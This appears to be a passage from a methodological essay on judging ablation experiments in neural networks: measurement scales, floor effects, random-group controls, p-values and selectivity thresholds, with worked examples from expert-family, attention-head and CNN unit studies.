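Loftus (1978) described this problem in psychology in *On interpretation of interactions*, using an imagined experiment in which people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds. Recall gets worse over time in two conditions, but more so in one. This doesn't show that people forget faster in that condition, because recall is only an indirect sign of how much information is left in memory, and nobody knows the exact curve that connects the two. Depending on the curve, forgetting could be faster in that condition, equally fast or slower. Knowing that the curve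 is S-shaped doesn't help unless one also knows its exact form.

In statistics, an interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another. Selectivity is an interaction because the effect of removing a family depends on the axis. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction removable if it disappears under some rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. In their example of a 100 km drive, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. The difference disappears when the change is measured in speed instead of time. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list right-or-wrong outcomes and scales with a maximum among the cases where such scaling matters, and benchmark accuracy has both properties.

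The only interactions that remain under every such rescaling are crossovers, where the order of two conditions reverses. Researchers can look for these in an ablation grid by comparing two families on the same axis. In Command A+, removing the mathematics family raises solution NLL on mathematics by 0.37 nats, while removing the code family raises it by 0.17. The order reverses on code, where removing the code family raises NLL by 0.49 nats and removing the mathematics family raises it by at most about 0.08, the largest off-target effect reported for that family. Rescaling either axis in a way that preserves the order of effects can't undo this reversal, so the reversal is fairly strong evidence that the two families have different functions.

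Like a double dissociation, the crossover doesn't show that either family is a module, and the selectivity ratio still depends on the scale. Nor does the crossover show how accuracy changes, because two models with the same average NLL can solve different numbers of problems. Accuracy therefore can't be obtained by rescaling NLL. Removing the code family changed nothing on HumanEval, so that benchmark gives no evidence that code depends more on the code family than on the mathematics family.

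### Ceilings and floors

The distortion is worst at the ends of a scale. A model that answers nearly every question correctly can lose a lot of confidence before its score moves. This will make the family look selective when it isn't if it happens on an off-target axis, and unimportant if it happens on the family's own axis. Salomone and colleagues were right to draw no verdict from the near-maximum Belebele scores, because the lack of damage there was not evidence of selectivity.

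A removal can also do so much harm that accuracy cannot fall any further. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 24 layers. Six layers use standard attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and the other 18 use linear attention, a variant that needs less computation. Borobia and colleagues disabled all the layers of one type and then all of the other.

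| Qwen3.5-0.8B | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 48.9% | 35.0% | 51.6% | 7.6 |
| Without linear attention | 25.0% | 0% | 26.8% | 268,337 |
| Without standard attention | 21.4% | 0% | 34.1% | 625 |

Removing either linear attention or standard attention leaves the model scoring about 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing would give on four-option questions, and zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On these two tests, the two types of layer look equally essential. But perplexity rises about 35,200-fold without linear attention and 82-fold without standard attention. Removing linear attention is also worse on HellaSwag, where the model without standard attention still scores some way above chance.

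Borobia and colleagues found the same contrast when they removed 18 layers at random. Average accuracy across five benchmarks was 19.9%, almost the same as the 20.2% after removing the 18 linear layers, but average perplexity was about 1.7 million, more than six times as high. The linear layers therefore appear about as important as random ones when measured by accuracy, but less important when measured by perplexity.

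Perplexity is not simply the better measure. A model with a perplexity of 625 already fails most of these tests, so it is unclear what further ability it would lose if its perplexity rose to 268,337. The comparison between the two types of layer is also unequal, because one removal disables three times as many layers as the other. Disabling fewer layers, so that accuracy stays above the floor, would give a more useful comparison on either measure.

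Scores near the floor can rise after a removal. Falcon-H1-0.5B, another small model in the study, scored 22.3% on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. Its score rose to 26.3% after Borobia and colleagues disabled its alternative to attention. The damaged model may just have become less likely to pick the popular wrong answers, and had probably not become more truthful.

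### Overall accuracy and accuracy by class

An early dispute about image classifiers shows how averaging over a whole benchmark can hide selective damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that respond mainly to one class of image are especially important. They scored each unit's class selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

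where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activity on all the others. The score is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. This is selectivity of response, whereas the selectivity ratio in an ablation test concerns damage.

Morcos and colleagues silenced units one at a time and measured the damage across all classes together. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage (correlation 0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so silencing more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. The researchers concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, that highly selective units might even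 harm a network's performance, and that studying networks through such units could be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the removals and also measured accuracy for each class. One of their networks sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responds to beds. Silencing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. The overall score barely moved because a loss of 23 percentage points in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.06 points if the other classes stay the same.

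The apparent role of selectivity reverses between the two measures. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that ablating more selective units in this network did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but more damage to the class that suffered most. They describe the two sets of results as compatible.

Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes could exaggerate the damage, because some class will do badly by chance. But chance is an unlikely explanation here, because silencing a random set of units had a negligible effect on the accuracy of individual classes, and the classes that suffered most matched what the silenced unit responded to. For a unit that responds to waterfalls, these were classes such as waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

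*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that backups can also distort tests that measure each class separately, and that silencing a unit can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units. To find out, researchers trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews the results and concludes that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. A trained network can thus rely on a bed detector even though another network could learn to recognise bedrooms without one.

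### Two ways to read a disagreement

Salomone and colleagues interpret disagreement between measures about a family of experts as a sign that the claim of modularity is fragile. If a family really serves mathematics, removing it should selectively damage mathematical performance, whether one measures that by accuracy or by likelihood. A verdict that holds on only one measure may result from small samples or from the measure's scale.

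The other interpretation is that the measures test different capabilities. Predicting the wording of a problem, assigning a high probability to a given solution and producing a solution are different tasks, and a model may use different experts for each. A 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues provides some evidence for this at the level of neurons, as multiple-choice and written versions of similar content shared only about a third of their top neurons. If the measures do test different capabilities, both verdicts can be correct, but any claim has to be specific to the measure used. The Command A+ results support the claim that removing these experts makes program text harder to predict, but not the claim that they are the model's code module.

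More data could help distinguish the two interpretations. A disagreement caused by sampling noise should shrink as the number of questions grows, and one caused by the scale should shrink when the researcher compares axes on which the intact model performs about equally well. If the disagreement persists after both checks, it probably reflects different capabilities. That explanation already seems likely for the code family, since predicting an exercise and solving it are such different tasks. For the mathematics family, the verdict depends on a handful of questions, and either interpretation could be right.

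Which measure to use also depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to prune experts needs to know whether users will get worse answers, so accuracy on realistic tasks matters more to her than NLL. A researcher who wants to know what kind of text a group of experts processes can rely on NLL.

Naming the measure carries a risk, because a researcher who can redefine the capability after seeing the results can defend almost any claim. For example, they could say that a failed mathematics module is really a module for short mathematical answers. The narrower claim about the bed unit is credible because the unit's responses indicated which kinds of place the network would recognise less well without it. A comparable test for the mathematics family would be to predict, before removing it, that MMLU-Pro scores will fall in physics and engineering but not in law or history.

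## Comparing the damage with that of random groups

A capability can get worse simply because the researcher removed a lot of the model. Training adjusted each layer to the output of the others, so almost any large removal gives later layers input they handle less well.

The random null, the damage from ablating random groups of the same size, measures this general harm. Each axis needs its own null because some axes are more fragile than others. In Command A+, the upper limit for random groups ranged from 0.08 nats on code to 0.64 on Arabic, so a rise of 0.3 nats would exceed the limit on code but not on Arabic.

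### How often a random group exceeds the limit

Salomone and colleagues set the limit at the mean of about ten random groups plus two standard deviations. If damage is normally distributed and the researcher knows its true mean and standard deviation, a random group exceeds this limit 2.3% of the time. The rate is higher when both are estimated from only ten groups, because the estimates are rough.

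Let $m$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the damage from $B$ random groups, and let $X$ be the damage from one more. The gap $X - m$ varies because $X$ varies and because $m$ is itself an estimate, so its variance is $1 + 1/B$ times the variance of $X$. Dividing by the estimated spread gives a t distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom:

$$\frac{X-m}{s\sqrt{1+1/B}} \sim t_{B-1}$$

The new group exceeds $m + 2s$ when this quantity is above $2/\sqrt{1+1/B}$. With ten draws the cut-off is 1.91, which a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom exceeds 4.4% of the time. With five draws the cut-off is 1.83 and the rate is 7.1%. To bring the rate back to 2.3%, the researcher would have to raise the threshold to $m + 2.43s$ with ten draws and $m + 3.14s$ with five.

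This correction doesn't change any of the verdicts for Command A+. If removing random groups does harm on average, the standard deviation is at most half the published limit, so the stricter multiplier raises the limit by at most 22%. For the Chinese family, the limit would rise from 0.42 to at most 0.51 nats, which is still below the low end of the family's interval (0.59). The other four families that exceeded the original limit also exceed the stricter one.

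The assumption of normality is a bigger worry. Suppose one of 128 experts is critical and the rest hardly matter. A random group of 16 contains the critical expert one time in eight, so ten random groups all miss it 26% of the time, and five all miss it 51% of the time. When that happens, the researcher gets a low limit that one in eight further random groups would exceed.

### Ranking the family among random groups

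Ranking avoids any assumption about the shape of the distribution. If a family is no different from a random group, it is just one more draw, and its damage is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B+1$ groups. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

where $b$ is the number of random groups that do at least as much damage as the family. If two of 99 random groups do, $p = 3/100 = 0.03$. Leaving out the added ones would give a p-value of zero to any family that beats every random group, as if a fluke were impossible.

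The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so the number of draws limits what the test can show.

| Random groups | Smallest p-value by rank | Chance that a random group exceeds mean plus two standard deviations, if damage is normal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 7.1% |
| 10 | 0.091 | 4.4% |
| 19 | 0.050 | 3.4% |
| 119 | 0.0083 | 2.4% |

With ten random draws, a family's rank-based p-value cannot get as low as 0.05, however much damage its removal does. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws. A researcher who tests six families and divides the threshold by six needs at least 119, since $1/120 = 0.05/6$.

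The disadvantage of ranking is that it ignores how much the damage differs. A family that does slightly more damage than every random group gets the same p-value as one that does fifty times more.

### Five random controls in three models

The two methods give sharply different verdicts on the results of Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which draws on earlier tokens in its own way. Xu looked for groups of heads whose focus rises and falls together across 2,000 texts, then tested each group by setting its output to zero. The models were Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, which have no experts, and OLMoE, which does.

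For comparison, Xu removed five random sets of heads, each the same size as the chosen group. The score for each test is $z = (d - m)/s$, where $d$ is the effect of removing the chosen group and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five random effects. The "synthetic" texts are artificial sequences in which the model should continue a repeated pattern. The OLMoE row covers the 637 texts Xu used to find the group.

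| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss (nats) | Change from random sets | $z$, loss | $z$, accuracy | $z$, target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | +1.83 | −1.97 | −2.68 |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | +2.05 | −1.16 | −2.06 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | +36.4 | −50.6 | −50.9 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | +1.95 | −9.9 | −52.5 |
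| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −5.64 | −0.22 | −2.97 |

In OLMo, the loss score is 36.4 on natural text and 1.83 on synthetic text, although removing the group did less damage on natural text (1.44 nats against 1.85). The natural-text score is higher because the random sets had nearly identical effects there, while their effects on synthetic text varied widely. With the spread from synthetic text, 0.69, the natural-text result would have scored about 2.3. Xu makes the same point and warns against reading 36.4 as the strongest effect.

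Five draws also give a poor estimate of the spread. Even for normally distributed data, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

In all four tests on Pythia and OLMo, none of the five random sets raised the loss as much as the chosen group, so the rank-based p-value is 0.17. If damage from random sets is assumed to be normally distributed, the p-values for OLMo are about 0.09 on synthetic text and 0.000003 on natural text. The rank-based value seems too cautious for natural text, where the chosen group raised the loss by about 1.5 nats more than the nearest random set. But the value of 0.000003 depends on the tail of a distribution that Xu sampled only five times. With another 14 random sets per test, the rank-based p-value could be as low as 0.05 without assuming a normal distribution.

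Xu counts a test as a pass if at least one measure has a score beyond 1.8 and all three measures move in the direction of damage. A random set would exceed 1.8 on a single measure about 9% of the time. Xu reports that all the passes in Pythia and OLMo had a score beyond 5, but the two synthetic tests reached only 2.7 and 2.1, so those two are weak evidence that the groups are special.

### A large score without much damage

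Removing the Pythia group on natural text raised the loss only from 5.96 to 6.01 nats, but the target logit fell from 12.19 to 9.19, a drop 52.5 standard deviations larger than with random sets. The target logit is the raw score that the model gives the correct token before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. "Logit" here does not mean the log-odds of a success rate.

Xu concludes that the group does specific work and that later layers partly make up for its absence. A simpler explanation is possible. The loss on one token is

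$$\text{loss} = \ln\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_{\text{target}}$$

where $z_j$ is the raw score of token $j$. If the target's score falls by 3.00 on average and the loss rises by 0.05, the sum term must have fallen by 2.95. The scores of the competing tokens therefore fell almost as much. Lowering every score by the same amount leaves every probability unchanged, so much of the 52.5 may reflect a shift that has no effect on the model's predictions.

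Accuracy is better evidence that the group matters. It fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, which is 9.9 standard deviations below the average for random groups. Xu recommends the target logit as the main measure, but it deserves little weight when the probabilities barely change.

In OLMoE, removing the group lowered the loss by 0.65 nats on the texts where Xu had found it and by 1.25 nats on the others. Removing the random sets also lowered the loss, by 0.08 and 0.20 nats. The scores are −5.6 and −12.9, so a rule based only on their size would count this as a clear success. Xu counts it as a failure because the removal should have done harm. The target logit fell on the texts where Xu had found the group. Xu describes this as the wrong direction, although a fall counts as damage under the study's own criteria.

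Xu suggests that these heads mostly add noise. Alternatively, the model may often have been confidently wrong, since its loss on the other texts was 7.65 nats before any removal. Damage that makes such a model less confident can lower its loss without making it more accurate. OLMoE is the only mixture-of-experts model in the study, and Xu doesn't claim that the result holds for others.

### Matching by layer

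A random group of the right size can still be a poor comparison if it is in a different part of the model. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time in LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes both images and text. Average picture-naming accuracy was 20.2% with noise in the first layer and 71.9% with noise in the last.

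Xu's strongest result may have this problem. The ten OLMo heads are all in the first two layers. In the synthetic tests, Xu drew the random heads from the same layers as the chosen group, but doesn't mention doing so for natural text. If the random heads for natural text came from the whole model, the difference in damage might show only that early heads matter more than late ones. Drawing them from the whole model would also help explain why ablating the random sets did so little damage.

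A component's layer can affect the kind of damage as well as the amount. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in one component at a time, in five models with about a billion parameters each. They scored the models' writing for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Damage to early layers caused more problems with grammar and meaning, while damage to late-middle layers caused more problems with sounds and fluency. A group of early components could therefore look selective for grammar when compared with random groups from later layers, even if random groups from early layers would cause the same problems.

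Roll and colleagues compare components only when the model, the layer and the share of zeroed weights are the same. In these comparisons, at least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of responses after damage to attention and in 59.4% after damage to the feed-forward blocks (the part that experts replace in a mixture-of-experts model). The mix of symptoms still differed when they compared cases with a similar total number of symptoms. Matching on total damage helps separate the kind of harm from its size.

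The simplest way to match a random group to a family of experts is to draw the same number of experts from each layer as the family has there. The Command A+ comparison probably does this already, since each family seems to have 16 experts in every layer.

### Matching by use and activation size

Experts also differ in how many tokens they process. A family chosen by lift receives more of the routing on its own text than most random groups do. If the Arabic family receives 40% of the routing on Arabic text and a typical random group receives 12.5%, blocking the family disrupts about three times as much routing. It would therefore probably do more damage to Arabic even if the family's experts did nothing special for the language.

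Whether to correct for this depends on the claim. If the claim is that the model depends on these experts for Arabic, heavy use on Arabic is part of the claim, and matching on it would remove some of the effect of interest. Matching on routing mass for text in general is better, since it stops a group from passing just because it is heavily used on all text. If the claim is that lift picks out experts that matter more than others with the same workload, the random groups should match the family's routing mass on Arabic.

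That stricter match can be impossible, because if the family already contains most of the experts that process a lot of Arabic, few are left to draw from. A researcher could instead remove many random groups with different routing masses, plot the damage against the mass, and check whether the family's damage lies above the trend. Salomone and colleagues matched only the number of experts, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the on-target damage comes from heavy use.

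Random groups of neurons should also match the tested group in activation size, so that a few neurons with very large outputs aren't mistaken for a module. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) checked for a related problem. They selected the units (single entries in the vector that a layer passes on) whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

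They then repeated the selection using only grammatical sentences, half of them falsely labelled ungrammatical. If their rule mainly found units with unusually large or variable activity, it should have picked the same units from both halves of this fake data. The two selections overlapped by only 1%, compared with 63% to 95% for the real contrasts. This is good evidence that the rule did not simply pick the most active or variable units, although a comparison with random units of similar activation size would test this more directly.

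### How group size changes the contrast

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also show how the gap between chosen and random groups depends on group size. They studied 67 grammatical phenomena, such as agreement between subject and verb, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they used 500 sentence pairs to select units and another 500 to measure accuracy. A model is correct on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They drew random groups with four seeds.

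The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Units removed | Method | Chosen units | Random units | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 | 5.5 |
| 1% | zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 | 4.5 |
| 5% | zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 | 1.2 |
| 1% | average | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 | 1.4 |

Ablating 5% of units instead of 0.5% multiplies the damage from random groups by 13, but the damage from chosen units by less than three. At 5%, most of the damage from the chosen units is damage that any group of that size would do. The larger chosen group also includes units with a weaker link to the phenomenon. Guessing gets half the pairs right, so accuracy has limited room to fall, which may reduce the difference between chosen and random groups in the most damaged models.

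The largest ratio and the largest difference occur at different sizes, so no single size is best on these figures. Testing only 5% might suggest that the chosen units are barely special, while testing 0.5% would show them to be more than five times as damaging as random ones. Reporting several sizes avoids having to choose. Salomone and colleagues removed one expert in eight. Runs with four or eight experts per family would show whether smaller families stand out more from random groups.

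The method of removal also matters. In the last row, the researchers replaced the units' activity with an average instead of zero. The damage from chosen units hardly changed, but the damage from random units more than tripled. The researchers used a single average over all units and layers, which may have been an unusual value for many units. This makes the test harsher than replacing each unit's activity with its own average.

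Averages over models also hide large differences. Removing the chosen 1% of units lowered accuracy by 20.9 points in Gemma but by only 0.8 in DeepSeek, less than the average drop from removing random units across the seven models. Each removal was scored on the phenomenon used to select the units, so the results show that the units matter to that phenomenon but not whether other abilities survive.

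### Where the random groups come from

The researcher also has to decide whether random groups may include members of the chosen group. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) show that this can reverse a result. They tested six circuits, or sets of connections for a single task. Two came from tiny models compiled from known programs, and all the tests confirmed them. Earlier researchers had discovered the other four:

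- the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, the same name-picking circuit that Miller and colleagues re-examined;
- the greater-than circuit in GPT-2, which completes a range of years with a later year;
- the induction circuit in a small model, which continues a repeated sequence;
- the docstring circuit in a small model, which predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function.

The table summarises the five tests and the results for these four circuits.

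| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Does the circuit alone beat the full model about as often as the reverse? | none pass |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, are the model's scores unrelated to its intact scores? | only induction passes |
| Minimality | Does every connection matter more than connections added at random? | induction and docstring pass |
| Sufficiency | Is the circuit alone closer to the full model than random circuits are? | depends on the size of the random circuits |
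| Partial necessity | Does removing the circuit do more harm than removing random circuits? | docstring depends on where the random circuits come from |

The minimality result for docstring is doubtful because, according to the paper's appendix, only induction passes among the discovered circuits. In the sufficiency test, the two GPT-2 circuits did better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, while induction and docstring did better than random circuits containing 30%.

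Partial necessity is the test closest to a random null for experts. Shi and colleagues removed 100 random circuits and used a binomial test to check whether removing the chosen circuit does more damage than removing at least 90% of all possible random ones. To pass at the 0.05 level, its removal must do more damage than at least 96 of the 100 random removals. The requirement is the same for a rank-based p-value of 0.05, since $(4+1)/101$ is just under 0.05. But with 1,000 random removals, the binomial test would require more damage than about 92% of them, and the rank-based test about 95%.

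All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. Random circuits from the whole model can include some of the docstring circuit's connections, and removing a few of these may be enough to break the task.

Drawing random groups from the rest of the model tests whether the chosen experts matter more than the others. Drawing them from the whole model tests whether a random choice could have done as much damage. The argument behind the rank-based p-value treats the chosen group as one more draw from the same pool, so it applies only when the random groups come from the whole model. If the chosen group contains the model's one critical expert by luck, random groups from the rest of the model can never contain it, and the chosen group will do more damage in every comparison.

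Excluding the chosen group can also leave too few components for the random groups to differ much. Xu removed 25 of the 56 heads in seven layers of Pythia. If the random sets excluded those heads, as Xu's general procedure requires, they were drawn from only 31 heads. Any two sets of 25 then shared at least 19 heads, so five such sets provide much less information than five independent draws.

The method of removal also affected this test. When Shi and colleagues replaced activity with that from an altered sentence, removing the greater-than or indirect-object circuit did more harm than removing every connection in the model. This did not happen when they set activity to zero. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough on its own to judge it.

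### Giving random groups the same search

A comparison is also unfair if the researcher searches for the best result with the chosen group but not with the random ones. Yang and colleagues' picture-naming study shows how much a search can add. They wanted to reproduce the errors of 278 people with aphasia who had named 175 pictures. They tried 4,000 settings, which varied the layer, the share of units and the amount of noise, and ran each setting with 50 random seeds. To count as a match, results had to differ from a person's by no more than people vary when they repeat the test, in at least six of seven response categories.

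The model matched 97.8% of people with the best setting and seed for each person, and 55.8% with the same settings but the median seed. Yang and colleagues test the 97.8% against a rate of 13.4% for one setting picked at random, so part of the gap comes from the search itself. They also made a more even comparison, with five random tries on each side, in which real results from the damaged model matched 34.9% of people and artificially generated error counts matched 25.8%.

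They also compared random units with the units that had responded most strongly during picture naming. On a shared set of 20 seeds, the model matched 58.3% of people with noise in the responsive units and 59.4% with noise in random units. The choice of units made no visible difference to how many people the model could match.

This is weaker evidence against special units than it seems. The settings added noise to up to 100% of a layer's units, and at 100% the two groups are identical. At 50%, the random group contains about half of the responsive units. The best setting for each person could also be chosen separately for each group, which may have compensated for differences between the units. The researchers compared only total matches, so it is unclear whether individual settings behave differently. A sharper test would damage 1% or 5% of units, with the layer and the amount of noise fixed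 in advance.

Likewise, a researcher who tries 20 candidate families of experts and reports the one with the most on-target damage should compare it with the most damaging of 20 random groups, and repeat the random draw many times.

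## Deciding whether the damage is selective

In Command A+, ablating five of the six families harmed their own axis more than ablating random groups did. Whether these five count as modules depends on how much harm elsewhere is tolerable. Anywhere from none to all five pass, depending on the rule used.

### The two rules as formulas

Let $T$ be the on-target effect, $O$ the largest off-target effect, $N$ the upper limit for random groups and $c$ the selectivity bar. A family passes the point rule if

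$$T > N \quad\text{and}\quad O \le cT$$

The interval rule uses the unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals instead:

$$T_{\text{low}} > N \quad\text{and}\quad O_{\text{high}} < c\,T_{\text{low}}$$

Salomone and colleagues set $c$ at one third. For the mathematics family, the point rule therefore limits off-target effects to $0.37/3 = 0.123$ nats. The largest was 0.08, on general questions, so the family passes by 0.043. Under the interval rule, the limit falls to $0.33/3 = 0.110$, and the high end of the off-target effect's interval must be below it.

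The table gives these limits, in nats, for the five families that beat the random groups. Salomone and colleagues report the margins for Spanish and code, which they calculated before rounding. The other figures are calculated from their rounded effects.

| Family | Worst off-target effect | Limit, point rule | Margin, point rule | Limit, interval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.600 | +0.170 | 0.577 |
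| Mathematics | 0.08 | 0.123 | +0.043 | 0.110 |
| Spanish | 0.43 | 0.430 | +0.002 | 0.410 |
| Code | 0.17 | 0.163 | −0.009 | 0.130 |
| Chinese | 0.37 | 0.210 | −0.160 | 0.197 |

Of the three families with a positive margin, only Arabic also passes the interval rule. Spanish fails however narrow the interval around its off-target effect is, because the effect itself, 0.43, is above the limit of 0.410. Mathematics fails only because of uncertainty. Its off-target effect of 0.08 is below the limit of 0.110, so the upper end of that effect's interval, which the preprint doesn't report, must be about 0.11 or more.

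Rerunning the test at full precision did not change the result under the interval rule. Only the Arabic family passed, and removing it raised NLL on Arabic by 1.81 nats, against a limit of 0.69 for random groups. Under the point rule, Spanish now fails because its margin fell from +0.002 to −0.015. No other verdict changed, so that rule now counts two modules instead of three. Most effects shifted by no more than a few hundredths of a nat. These shifts are small compared with the effects but larger than the margins for Spanish and code, so it is partly luck that the point rule passed Spanish but not code in the first run.

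### Moving the selectivity bar

Nothing in the model makes one third the right threshold, so the next table applies the point rule to the published figures with other thresholds.

| Selectivity bar | Families that pass | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | none | 0 |
| 0.25 | mathematics, Arabic | 2 |
| One third | mathematics, Arabic, Spanish | 3 |
| 0.35 | mathematics, Arabic, Spanish, code | 4 |
| 0.60 | mathematics, Arabic, Spanish, code, Chinese | 5 |

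The result in the fourth row depends on rounding. The rounded effects give code a selectivity ratio of 0.347, but a miss of 0.009 nats on an effect of 0.49 nats implies a ratio of about 0.352. With exact figures, code would probably need a threshold slightly above 0.35 to pass.

The interval rule's verdict also depends on the bar. With the bar at one quarter, the limit for the Arabic family would be $0.25 \times 1.73 = 0.433$ nats. The measured effect on English was 0.43, so the high end of its interval would almost certainly be above the limit. Mathematics would fail in the same way, with a limit of 0.083 and a measured effect of 0.08, and the study would have found no modules. With the bar at one half, the limits for Arabic, Spanish and mathematics would be 0.87, 0.62 and 0.17 nats, well above the measured effects, so all three families would probably pass.

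Fixing the threshold in advance protects against choosing it to suit the count, but it doesn't make one third more meaningful than one quarter or one half. A reader with a specific use in mind, such as editing the model's Arabic, might have good reason to prefer another threshold.

### Testing the margin directly

The interval rule is also stricter than a 95% confidence level suggests, because it compares the low end of the on-target effect with the high end of the off-target effect. Two independent estimates are unlikely to be that far off in unfavourable directions at the same time.

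One can test the margin itself instead:

$$D = cT - O, \qquad \text{SE}(D) = \sqrt{c^2 s_T^2 + s_O^2}$$

Here $s_T$ and $s_O$ are the standard errors of the two effects, and the formula assumes that the effects were measured on separate texts. A family passes the test on $D$ if $D$ is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. The interval rule is always stricter, because it requires $D$ to exceed $1.96\,(c\,s_T + s_O)$, and a sum of two positive numbers is larger than the square root of the sum of their squares. When $c\,s_T$ and $s_O$ are equal, $D$ must be more than 2.77 standard errors above zero. A family exactly at the bar would then pass the interval rule by chance about 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the test on $D$.

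For mathematics, the two rules can give different verdicts. The interval from 0.33 to 0.41 implies that $s_T$ is about 0.020. If we assume that the off-target effect also has a standard error of 0.02, then $D = 0.043$ with a standard error of 0.021. This puts $D$ 2.05 standard errors above zero, so the family passes. Under the interval rule, the family fails because the high end of the off-target effect is $0.08 + 1.96 \times 0.02 = 0.119$, above the limit of 0.110.

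The two tests give different verdicts only if the off-target standard error is between roughly 0.015 and 0.021 nats. It may be larger, since the general family's effect on its own axis has an interval from 0.05 to 0.16, which implies a standard error of about 0.028. If the mathematics family's effect on that axis is equally uncertain, the mathematics family fails both tests. The released ablation results may be enough to check this.

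The sign and standard error of $D$ also show whether a family fails because it is not selective or because there is too little data. For Chinese, $D$ is −0.16, many times any plausible standard error, so the family is clearly not selective at a bar of one third. For code, $D$ is −0.009, and the uncertainty in the on-target effect alone contributes a standard error of 0.019. For Spanish, the figures are 0.002 and 0.011. The data therefore don't show whether the code and Spanish families are selective.

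Salomone and colleagues place every family except Arabic at the decision boundary. It would be more accurate to say that Arabic is a module, Chinese and general are not, and the other three families are undecided. The whole interval for general is below the limit for random groups. Reporting the result as "one in six" means counting the undecided families as failures.

### Significant here, not significant there

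The mathematics family appears slightly more selective than the Arabic family, with a measured ratio of 0.22 against 0.24, but the interval rule fails mathematics and passes Arabic. Arabic passes because its effects are large compared with their uncertainty.

Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*, point out that when one effect is significant and another is not, the difference between them is often not significant. Born (2019), in *Banishing "Black/White Thinking"*, turns their example into a classroom exercise about two drugs for mice. Drug A keeps mice on a rotating rod for 25 seconds longer and drug B for 10 seconds longer, each with a standard error of 10 seconds. The effect of A is significant ($p = 0.012$) and the effect of B is not ($p = 0.32$). Most students vote that A is significantly better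 than B, but the difference is 15 seconds with a standard error of $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} = 14$, which is not significant ($p = 0.29$).

The problem also arises when the two p-values are far from 0.05. Gelman (2019), in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, compares $p = 0.2$, which almost everyone would dismiss, with $p = 0.005$, which most would call strong evidence. The estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of each estimate, so the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors from zero.

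In neuroscience, where lesion studies supply the model for ablation tests, this mistake was about as common as the correct analysis. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, read 513 papers from five leading journals and found 157 whose authors could have made it. In 78 of these, the authors tested the difference between the two effects, and in the other 79 they compared significance levels at least once. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were confident that the missing test would have been significant in about a third of the faulty papers, but there was no way to tell for the rest.

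In one of their invented examples, which resembles an ablation test, researchers find that damage to one brain area makes rats significantly slower to escape from a water maze, while damage to two neighbouring areas has no significant effect. The researchers conclude that the first area has a specific role in spatial memory, but they haven't shown that damage there does more harm than damage to its neighbours. Likewise, a significant loss on mathematics and a non-significant loss on code don't show that removing experts hurts mathematics more than code.

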